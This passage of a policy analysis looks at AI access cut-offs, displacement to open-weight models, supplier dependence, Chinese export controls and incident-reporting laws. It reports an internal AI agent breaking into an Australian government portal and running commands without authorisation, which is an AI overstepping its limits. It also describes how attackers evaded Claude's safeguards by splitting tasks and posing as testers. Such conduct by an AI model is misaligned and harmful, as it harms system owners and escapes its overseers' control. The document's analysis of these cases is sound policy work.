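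In the second full week, use of Chinese models rose by 8% and use of US models fell by 26%, which looks more like displacement, but the way the newspaper counts can explain both changes. GLM-5.2, which came out on 17 June, joined the list with 2.11 trillion tokens, more than the whole Chinese increase of 1.58 trillion. Some of its users may have lost Fable 5, but a good new model attracts people anyway. 宋 noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the list in the same week. The newspaper therefore stopped counting Sonnet 4.6, which had ranked ninth the week before, behind a model with 1.69 trillion tokens. That could account for most or all of the US fall of 1.51 trillion.

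Few people had come to depend on Fable 5 when access was cut, because it had been available for only three days. It didn't make the list in the week of its release, when the ninth-placed model had 1.25 trillion tokens, according to 宋. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8, whose use rose by 36% in the first full week of the cut-off. Total use of the listed US models hardly changed that week, so many of Opus 4.8's new users probably came from older Claude models. But anyone who switched to it from Fable 5 stayed under Anthropic's monitoring.

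The June figures therefore give little support to Gomes's argument, but they don't refute it. The cut-off was short, and the same provider offered a good substitute. A company that lost a model it had used for a year, with no supervised replacement, would have much more reason to go elsewhere. A few hundred attackers also wouldn't be visible in totals that include millions of ordinary requests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 during its July investigation because commercial services had refused to help, not to save money, which makes this a clearer case of displacement. The team used the unsupervised model for defence, so displacement reduced harm here.

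### Downloads and shadow AI

Open-weight models matter most to the argument when people run them privately, which OpenRouter can't measure. Download counts are the usual alternative. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reports 968,000 downloads of Kimi K3 from Hugging Face. It also repeats a claim by the state news agency Xinhua that people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times.

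These download counts can't be the number of people running the models. If each Kimi K3 download had gone to a different person with the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends, those people would own about 62 million accelerators in total. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, including automated and repeated ones, so its count can be higher than the number of users. It can also be lower, since one download can supply a whole company.

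Download counts also don't record why people wanted a model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after Fable 5 had returned, so its downloads can't measure the effect of the June cut-off. But they show that an open-weight substitute can spread widely within weeks, which makes it more likely that someone looking for a model to misuse will find one.

Gomes's evidence on shadow AI comes from a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that the research firm Gartner ran between March and May 2025 (Gartner, 2025). It found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This supports the idea that people ignore bans when a tool is useful and easy to reach.

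The figure on employees' use of banned AI tools is weaker evidence that restricting a model displaces risk. It combines suspicion with evidence and doesn't show how many employees broke the rules, or how many would have used the same tools without a ban. The employers' bans also left the tools available to the public. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot escapes the employer's supervision, but the chatbot's provider can still monitor the request. The main danger is a leak of company data, which has little to do with whether attackers obtain a restricted model.

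A later Gartner survey suggests that approved tools don't stop people from using others. The survey covered 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026, according to Dynamic Business. Among employees who had AI tools from their employer, 88% also used personal ones for work. This percentage isn't comparable with the earlier survey's, which counts organisations rather than employees. But if most employees use personal tools even when they have approved ones, prohibition can't be the only reason.

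### What supervision can catch

An attacker who switches to a private model also escapes a provider that might have noticed the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic described an attack it had noticed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the attack with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes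 made up login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers still broke into a few of their targets.

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider could have watched the campaign or closed the group's accounts. A victim might have detected the intrusion, but would have seen only the part of the campaign aimed at it. Anthropic was able to see requests aimed at many organisations and warn some that had noticed nothing.

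The GTG-1002 attackers shouldn't have had access to Claude, because Anthropic didn't offer it in China. The access rule failed to keep them out, but monitoring caught them. They had accepted the risk of using an American company's service when they could have downloaded Chinese models for free. They may have thought those models were much worse for the job, or not expected Anthropic to notice. By AISI's measure, open-weight models were then well behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so keeping the group out might have reduced the harm for a while. Now that the campaign is public, a careful attacker has more reason to accept a weaker model that nobody monitors.

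Nobody knows how many campaigns Anthropic missed, so the case can't show the share of misuse that monitoring stops. Anthropic's account is also hard to check. Security researchers complained that the company had published no technical details others could use to look for the same attackers.

Even so, the warnings show that monitoring can prevent harm beyond the accounts it closes. The break-even test can include this by subtracting a further share, v, from the harm that remains under monitoring, so the condition becomes s · c < 1 − m − v. If m is 0.7, c is 0.5 and the warnings prevent another 10% of the harm, a cut-off does more harm than good once more than 40% of misusers can switch, down from 60% without the warnings.

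## Dependence on a supplier that can withdraw access

When users rely on a foreign supplier's AI model, another country's government can decide whether their tools keep working. A French hospital that loses access to Claude might replace it with a Chinese open-weight model, which is displacement. If it instead goes back to Claude when access returns, another order from the US government could cut it off again, even though nobody suspects the hospital of misuse. Dependence can harm a country before any cut-off, because a government that fears one has to pay for alternatives or accept the supplier's terms.

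### Who has the computing power

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins' 2024 count found that about four in five countries have no public cloud data centre. The 39 countries that do have one aren't necessarily independent, because a foreign company may own it.

In April 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, published a newer estimate in its *Sovereign AI Index*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the index gives the United States and China about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, which matches the sum of the two shares Gomes cites. All 50 top-ranked foundation models also come from those two countries. National Law Review cites a Stanford count of notable models released in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and no more than eight from any other country.

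Many governments are paying for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control, but most of these projects still rely on foreign partners. About 70% of those in the index have at least one, and four-fifths of the partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips.

Many national models are also built on another developer's model. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base. Alibaba cannot take back the weights these countries have already downloaded. But both countries will need a newer base model in a year or two, and only a few developers can supply one.

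### Frontier access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. Attackers already use these models, so defenders will need tools of similar strength. Two governments can withdraw the best of those tools within days. A country can therefore lose its best defensive models while attackers keep nearly equivalent ones through open weights or accounts under false names.

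Their evidence that AI helps defenders varies in strength. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers were able to patch it in time. This is a good example of what a country could lose if a supplier withdrew access. They also cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved over $2 million per breach on average. This is weaker evidence, because the study covers many kinds of automation besides frontier models, and organisations that buy such tools may also be better run.

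They accept that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They think a government short of money would almost certainly get more protection today from a pound spent on patching and passwords than from one spent on training a model.

The June 2026 order showed that withdrawal was a real danger. Customers who reached Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic, whichever company delivered the service. Most had no contractual remedy. Their contingency plans covered a supplier's failure but not a legal bar on a supplier that was working normally.

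French President Emmanuel Macron raised the problem that month at a G7 summit lunch attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he thought that sudden American cut-offs would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their models. Allied governments still kept working with Washington. In July, the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 together.

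The order may be an aberration, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, since Washington restored most access within weeks. But they expect governments to use such a tool again once it has worked. The November rule on foreign data centres partly supports that expectation, although it is much narrower and gives customers published limits to plan around.

A supplier's government can also exploit dependence without cutting off access. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between denying others access to a network and monitoring its traffic. A foreign ministry that asks a hosted model to find flaws in its software sends that software to servers another government may be able to inspect. Running an open-weight model on domestic servers avoids this.

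### What a middle power can own

Training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly every country. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, roughly what leading developers now use, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a government that paid for one competitive model would soon have to pay several times as much for the next.

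Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask which parts of AI a state can afford to control. They give only order-of-magnitude estimates of the costs.

| What the state controls | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
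| Training and operational data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the large developers |
| Testing of models, and people who can run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

Most governments can afford what the first row describes. The accelerators needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million, although serving a whole civil service would take many more accelerators.

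Alongside this national capacity, they recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing power with neighbours, train and keep skilled people, and maintain basic security. Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model for emergencies. They should store its weights themselves and regularly practise switching to it.

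Having two suppliers helps only if a customer is unlikely to lose access to both at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of being cut off in a given year. If the cut-offs are independent, the customer loses both in 1% of years. If both suppliers are American and a single US government order would cut off both, the chance of losing both stays close to 10%. A Chinese second supplier reduces that risk but creates others, and some government departments could never use one for sensitive work.

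An older model is enough for much defensive work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code or deciding which patches are urgent, but not for finding flaws that only the best models can find. Britain has money, researchers and its own testing institute, but it still can't buy continuous access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

### China's Announcement No. 48

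Dependent states have treated Chinese open-weight models as insurance against an American cut-off. But in July 2026 Chinese regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad, according to *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, a podcast from the research firm Trivium China. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence.

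The announcement also imposed a reporting duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets it come under foreign control. This applies even to exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, lists licensing model weights to foreigners among the exports that companies must register. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such an interim register in earlier revisions, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

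The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of large models, including weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out three tests, and a model needs to meet only one.

| Test | Draft threshold | Chinese models that met it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk |
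|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Ranking | World top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The first threshold is the same as in the abandoned US control on weights, and would not yet affect any Chinese model. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often limit computation by building large models that use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. The size test covers these models. A developer could avoid it by staying just below 2 trillion parameters, but Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

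The ranking test is the broadest and least predictable. No DeepSeek model had 2 trillion parameters in October, but one led OpenRouter's usage figures that month, which might be enough to require a licence. A company could also become subject to the rule because a rival fell out of a top ten.

Other entries in the draft would ban exports of some technology for generating malicious code, and of models that were trained on China's "core data" and provide services. Exporting AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws would require a licence if the tools met certain benchmarks. Defenders abroad use such tools too, so this entry could cause the same problems as the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

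### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

According to the Commerce Ministry's published answers, the export controls cover transfers of restricted technology out of China. A Chinese company isn't exporting a restricted model if it lets foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website. Installing the model on computers abroad is an export, though an automatic licence may be available if the company owns the cloud service that runs it.

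The Chinese draft is nearly the opposite of the June order, which required a licence for foreigners even to use a hosted model. Under the draft, customers can keep depending on a hosted service without a licence, but they would need Beijing's permission to have unpublished weights on their own machines, where nobody could cut them off.

The ministry makes two concessions for open-weight models. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and publishing restricted AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which would be approved almost as soon as the application is filed. The ministry therefore seems to treat publication as an export that it intends to allow. The registration form supports this reading, because it includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

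Kimi K3 is well over the size threshold, but its weights would stay outside the controls because Moonshot had already published them. Beijing gives up little by exempting them, since it couldn't recall the copies anyway. Moonshot would still need a licence for its unpublished training code and checkpoints, and for the weights of a successor of similar size. It could publish the successor's weights freely only as long as the ministry kept granting automatic licences.

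Early practice was permissive. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October post from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, which said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. That was within a week of the announcement, although state media had an interest in reporting that the system worked smoothly. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the proposed concessions until the final catalogue confirms them.

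The comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later, a Global Times commentary, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, still described the controls as proposed. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as Beijing making clear that it could stop the outflow of models, though it isn't doing so.

Developers may restrict their models before a rule is final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. The draft rule may have contributed, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep weights private, and Zhipu was already running security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

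Weaker offensive abilities should make new open-weight models less useful to criminals. Ding and Anderson also report the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But if Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of their best models, a foreign government's emergency model will fall further behind each year. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects similar uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen.

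### American pressure on the same models

The US and Chinese governments were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models at about the same time. In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports that the US government was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models in general, and two public objections that followed.

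The first was a letter of 22 July from the Little Tech Association on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association distinguished between a model that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction operates remotely and published weights that an American company runs on its own servers. It accepted stricter security and procurement rules for remotely operated models in government and critical infrastructure, but saw no reason to apply them to locally run weights unless the foreign company kept some control or could see the data. That seems right for spying and cut-offs, but running the weights locally doesn't remove any hidden flaws in them.

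Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

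US restrictions on Chinese models could affect allies as well as Americans. Many foreign users download weights from American websites or run them on American cloud services, and a multinational company might drop a Chinese model everywhere to avoid sanctions. A state that chose Chinese weights to avoid depending on the US could therefore still depend on it for access. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the computers to run them. The copies would keep working after a ban, although a government might still have to decide whether to defy it.

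### How precautions weaken later restrictions

Precautions against a cut-off can make later restrictions less effective. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. These systems remain in use, regardless of how reliable GPS has been since.

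Commey's first proposition gives a way to estimate the effect for AI. Subtracting a group's discounted years of access under restriction from the years it would have under open release leaves

1 / (λ + ρ)

as the time the restriction takes away. The more quickly a group finds substitutes, the less time it loses.

Suppose that fear of cut-offs leads governments and companies to fund more open-weight models, and that this doubles the rate of useful foreign releases from 0.5 to 1 a year. The attackers' substitution rate rises from 0.95 to 1.45, so they lose 0.56 discounted years to a later restriction instead of 0.77. If the defenders' rate rises by the same amount, from 0.70 to 1.20, their loss falls from 0.95 years to 0.65. The restriction then sets both groups back less, but in this example defenders gain more time (0.30 years) than attackers do (0.21 years).

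A government can guard against losing access by paying for a new open-weight model, but this helps anyone who downloads the model, including attackers. If it instead buys computers to run existing models and lets only its own agencies and hospitals use them, it mainly speeds up defenders. In the same example, that would cut the defenders' loss to 0.65 years and leave the attackers' at 0.77. A supplier's government that wants its restrictions to keep working should therefore prefer that its allies spend their money on computers rather than on new open-weight models.

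Most models that countries build for themselves probably do little to help attackers for now, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already available and few countries can build anything better. Businesses and governments that adopt Chinese models in case another supplier withdraws access may have a larger effect. Even when the weights are free, this adoption gives Chinese developers customers, reputation and a reason to keep releasing models.

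### Dependence as leverage

Dependence can also be defended, because a supplier that can withdraw access can require customers to guard weights, screen users or report misuse. A customer with no alternative is likely to agree. If every state had its own frontier model, no outside government could insist on these measures.

Suppliers have already used this leverage. The UAE, which has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The deal shows that a rich and ambitious state will accept conditions, but these conditions mainly served the US in its rivalry with China. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports came closer to a security condition, because it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained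 on them.

Competition between the United States and China limits what either supplier can demand. China's Commerce Ministry has promised easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that dislikes American safety conditions could turn to China for lighter ones, unless the two countries set similar conditions. Some dependent states also have leverage. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

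A supplier also has leverage only if customers can keep their access by meeting its conditions. The June order gave foreign users no such option. A British hospital with excellent security lost Fable 5 along with everyone else and could do nothing to get it back. Woodward and Rogoyski want supplier governments to publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first and preserve access for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. Those commitments would make a sudden cut-off less likely and give foreign customers a reason to accept safety conditions instead of looking for another supplier.

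## What reporting duties add and what they miss

A reporting duty takes nothing away from users, so it gives them almost no reason to look for another supplier and avoids most of the displacement that a restriction can cause. But it prevents harm only if somebody acts on the information. Unlike a licensing rule, which keeps a model unreleased until officials approve it, a reporting duty lets the company carry on if officials do nothing.

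In the break-even test for cut-offs, reports can increase v, the share of harm that warnings prevent, if officials use them to alert victims or other providers. The size of the increase depends on what companies have to report and to whom.

### From an event to a decision

A report can prevent harm only if the developer notices the event, recognises the duty to report it, and sends the report in time to an office that can use it. Officials there then have to understand what happened and act soon enough. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, only about one event in three would lead to useful action.

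A developer may fail to notice an event among billions of model runs. Legal deadlines for reporting usually start when the developer discovers the event or has good reason to believe it happened, so a developer that rarely checks its logs may never face a deadline. Its lawyers may also decide that the event falls outside the legal definition of a reportable event.

Officials may fully understand a report and still have no power over the model. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Leadership Now Project, a group of US business leaders, wants Congress to require incident reports and to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Incident reports also arrive only after something has gone wrong. The voluntary US scheme set up in June 2026 can inform officials before a release, but developers can decline to take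 part.

### Four laws compared

President Biden created the first US reporting duty for frontier models by executive order in October 2023. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished a permanent rule on quarterly reports.

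The European Union and three US states have since passed laws of their own.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Independent audits from January 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
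| What companies report | Models that reach the threshold; serious incidents and possible remedies | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents | The same as California, plus audit reports |
| Deadline | Two weeks for a new model; "without undue delay" for incidents | 15 days for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | 72 hours for incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

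The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which many leading developers have signed, sets more exact deadlines. Signatories send a first report within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. The Commission can act on a report by requiring the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

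The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines incidents much more narrowly. A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It can also be a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

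That last condition leaves a serious gap for a government that relies on access restrictions. If a hostile country stole a restricted model and used it quietly, California's law wouldn't require the developer to report the theft, even though the restriction no longer kept the model from that country. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days. California's law also wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which caused no known deaths or injuries and no known damage near $1 billion.

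A California report contains the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review it and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Other defenders may learn little from the reports, because they are exempt from public records requests and the office will publish only anonymised totals each year from 2027.

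New York's law will be stricter about timing. The final version also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators dropped independent audits from the law during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The penalties in the table come from a summary by the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50.

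Illinois then became the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of an incident, but the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. The $3 million maximum comes from Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, which was written before the governor signed the bill.

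The state penalties are small for the companies they cover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the largest EU fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. California requires all developers that train frontier models to report incidents, but it penalises only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, both OpenAI and the government caused delays. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching public medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. According to emails reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to run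 commands on the server without a password, read some internal files and created a small test file.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
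| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have heard about it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. It sent its warning to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held only aggregated data, but that three other government health websites may have been affected. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

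Even if all four laws had applied in full, they probably wouldn't have required a report to Australia. Nobody died or suffered a known injury, and the damage was far below California's $1 billion threshold. The agent got round blocks on an Australian server, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The breach therefore falls outside California's definition and the matching one in Illinois. New York's final law borrows key definitions from California, so it probably wouldn't cover the breach either.

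The EU code comes closest because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But EU duties apply to models on the European market, and this agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Any EU report would have gone to EU officials, and any California report to state officials. California's law doesn't list foreign governments among those who may receive its reports, so the Australian government might still have depended on OpenAI's email.

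If the breach had instead been reportable and OpenAI had first had enough facts on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline by 17 August and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August. The 72-hour deadline would have saved 26 days. None of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach, which made up most of the delay before its email.

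During those 83 days, the portal's owners didn't know that an AI agent had found a way in, and another attacker might have found the same flaw. A useful law would therefore need a wider definition, regular checks of what agents do, and direct notice to the owner of the affected system. Jose and Thomas report that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should first consider enforcing existing hacking laws. Enforcement might deter carelessness, but prosecutors may struggle to prove criminal intent when nobody told the agent to break in.

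Aviation offers a model for collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. NASA doesn't regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days. A similar system for AI could collect reports of many more events than California's does, but somebody would have to sort through them. Project Glasswing has already sent software maintainers reports faster than they can fix the flaws.

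Congress may widen the reporting duty. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and override only state laws less strict than the bill. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December.

### Reports on a company's own promises

California also requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and fines them for breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 12 companies commit to in such frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

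Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The study measured what companies had written, so a company might do better or worse in practice.

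Fining a company for breaking its own framework can encourage it to write a vague one. A developer that promises to delay any model above a stated level of risk can be fined for releasing one, but it risks little if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures". Companies could still improve their frameworks by adopting each other's commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%.

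Illinois's auditors may find problems that a company doesn't report. They will have access to unredacted documents, they can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. The audit covers the framework and related disclosures, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate part of the Act. Auditors will have to assess internal controls, so they might notice that a company rarely reviews its agents' logs. But if a company promises little in its framework, it can pass the audit without doing much.

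### Models below the thresholds

A threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly every open-weight model discussed so far. By ChinaTalk's count, the largest Chinese training runs had used only about a fifth of that by October 2026. Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network and still not count as a frontier model under California's definition. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers the largest of these models, but not DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

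The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Gomes points out that this covers smaller models without imposing the main duties for systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify this, but officials first have to know about the model.

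Modified models are even harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose someone removes V3's safeguards by training it ten times on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual estimate, this takes 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 100,000 tokens, or about 2.2 × 10^16 operations. The threshold, a third of V3's training computation, is about 50 million times as high.

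California counts the computation used in later fine-tuning towards a model's total, but a person becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or plan to use, enough computation themselves to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards on a rented computer therefore has no duty to report. A threshold low enough to cover that person would also cover thousands of harmless hobbyists. Rules based on what a modified model can do would match the danger better, but somebody would have to find and test the model.

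California has ways to adapt. Members of the public can report incidents, which could help with open-weight models because their developers can't see how people use them. The state may review these reports but, unlike with developers' reports, it doesn't have to. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### Foreign developers and withheld releases

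A foreign company can often ignore a country's reporting laws if it has no staff or assets there. The EU has more power over a company that sells hosted access in Europe than over one that only publishes weights. China's new registration duty gives information about Chinese exports only to Beijing. A government may therefore learn most from its reporting law about domestic companies, which it already knows well.

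Companies might also avoid a reporting duty by withholding a model from the places that impose it. Users there would then lose access even though no official had restricted it. Technology companies have already withheld or delayed products over other rules. Google did not launch its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 2023, after the Irish data regulator had raised privacy questions. In 2024 Meta withheld multimodal models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple delayed AI features there because of competition law.

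Those rules could change how a product worked or what data a company could use, whereas an incident report mostly takes staff time. There is no good public evidence that a company has withheld a model just to avoid reporting on it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in July 2026, when reporting duties already applied in California and the EU. But Anthropic is based in California, so it couldn't easily escape that state's law, and nobody can count the models that smaller companies decided not to offer.

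New York will provide a better test from January 2027. According to MultiState, the state's law covers models developed or operated there, so a developer based elsewhere could try to avoid it by blocking New York users. If companies begin to release models later in New York than in neighbouring states, the law may well be the reason.

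## Supervised alternatives and how they change the effect of restrictions

Reporting duties let officials know what companies do, but they give people who have lost access to a model no reason to stay where officials can see them. A governed alternative might give them one. Gomes compares three regimes and expects activity to end up in a different place under each.

| Regime | Where activity goes | What authorities can still see |
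|---|---|---|
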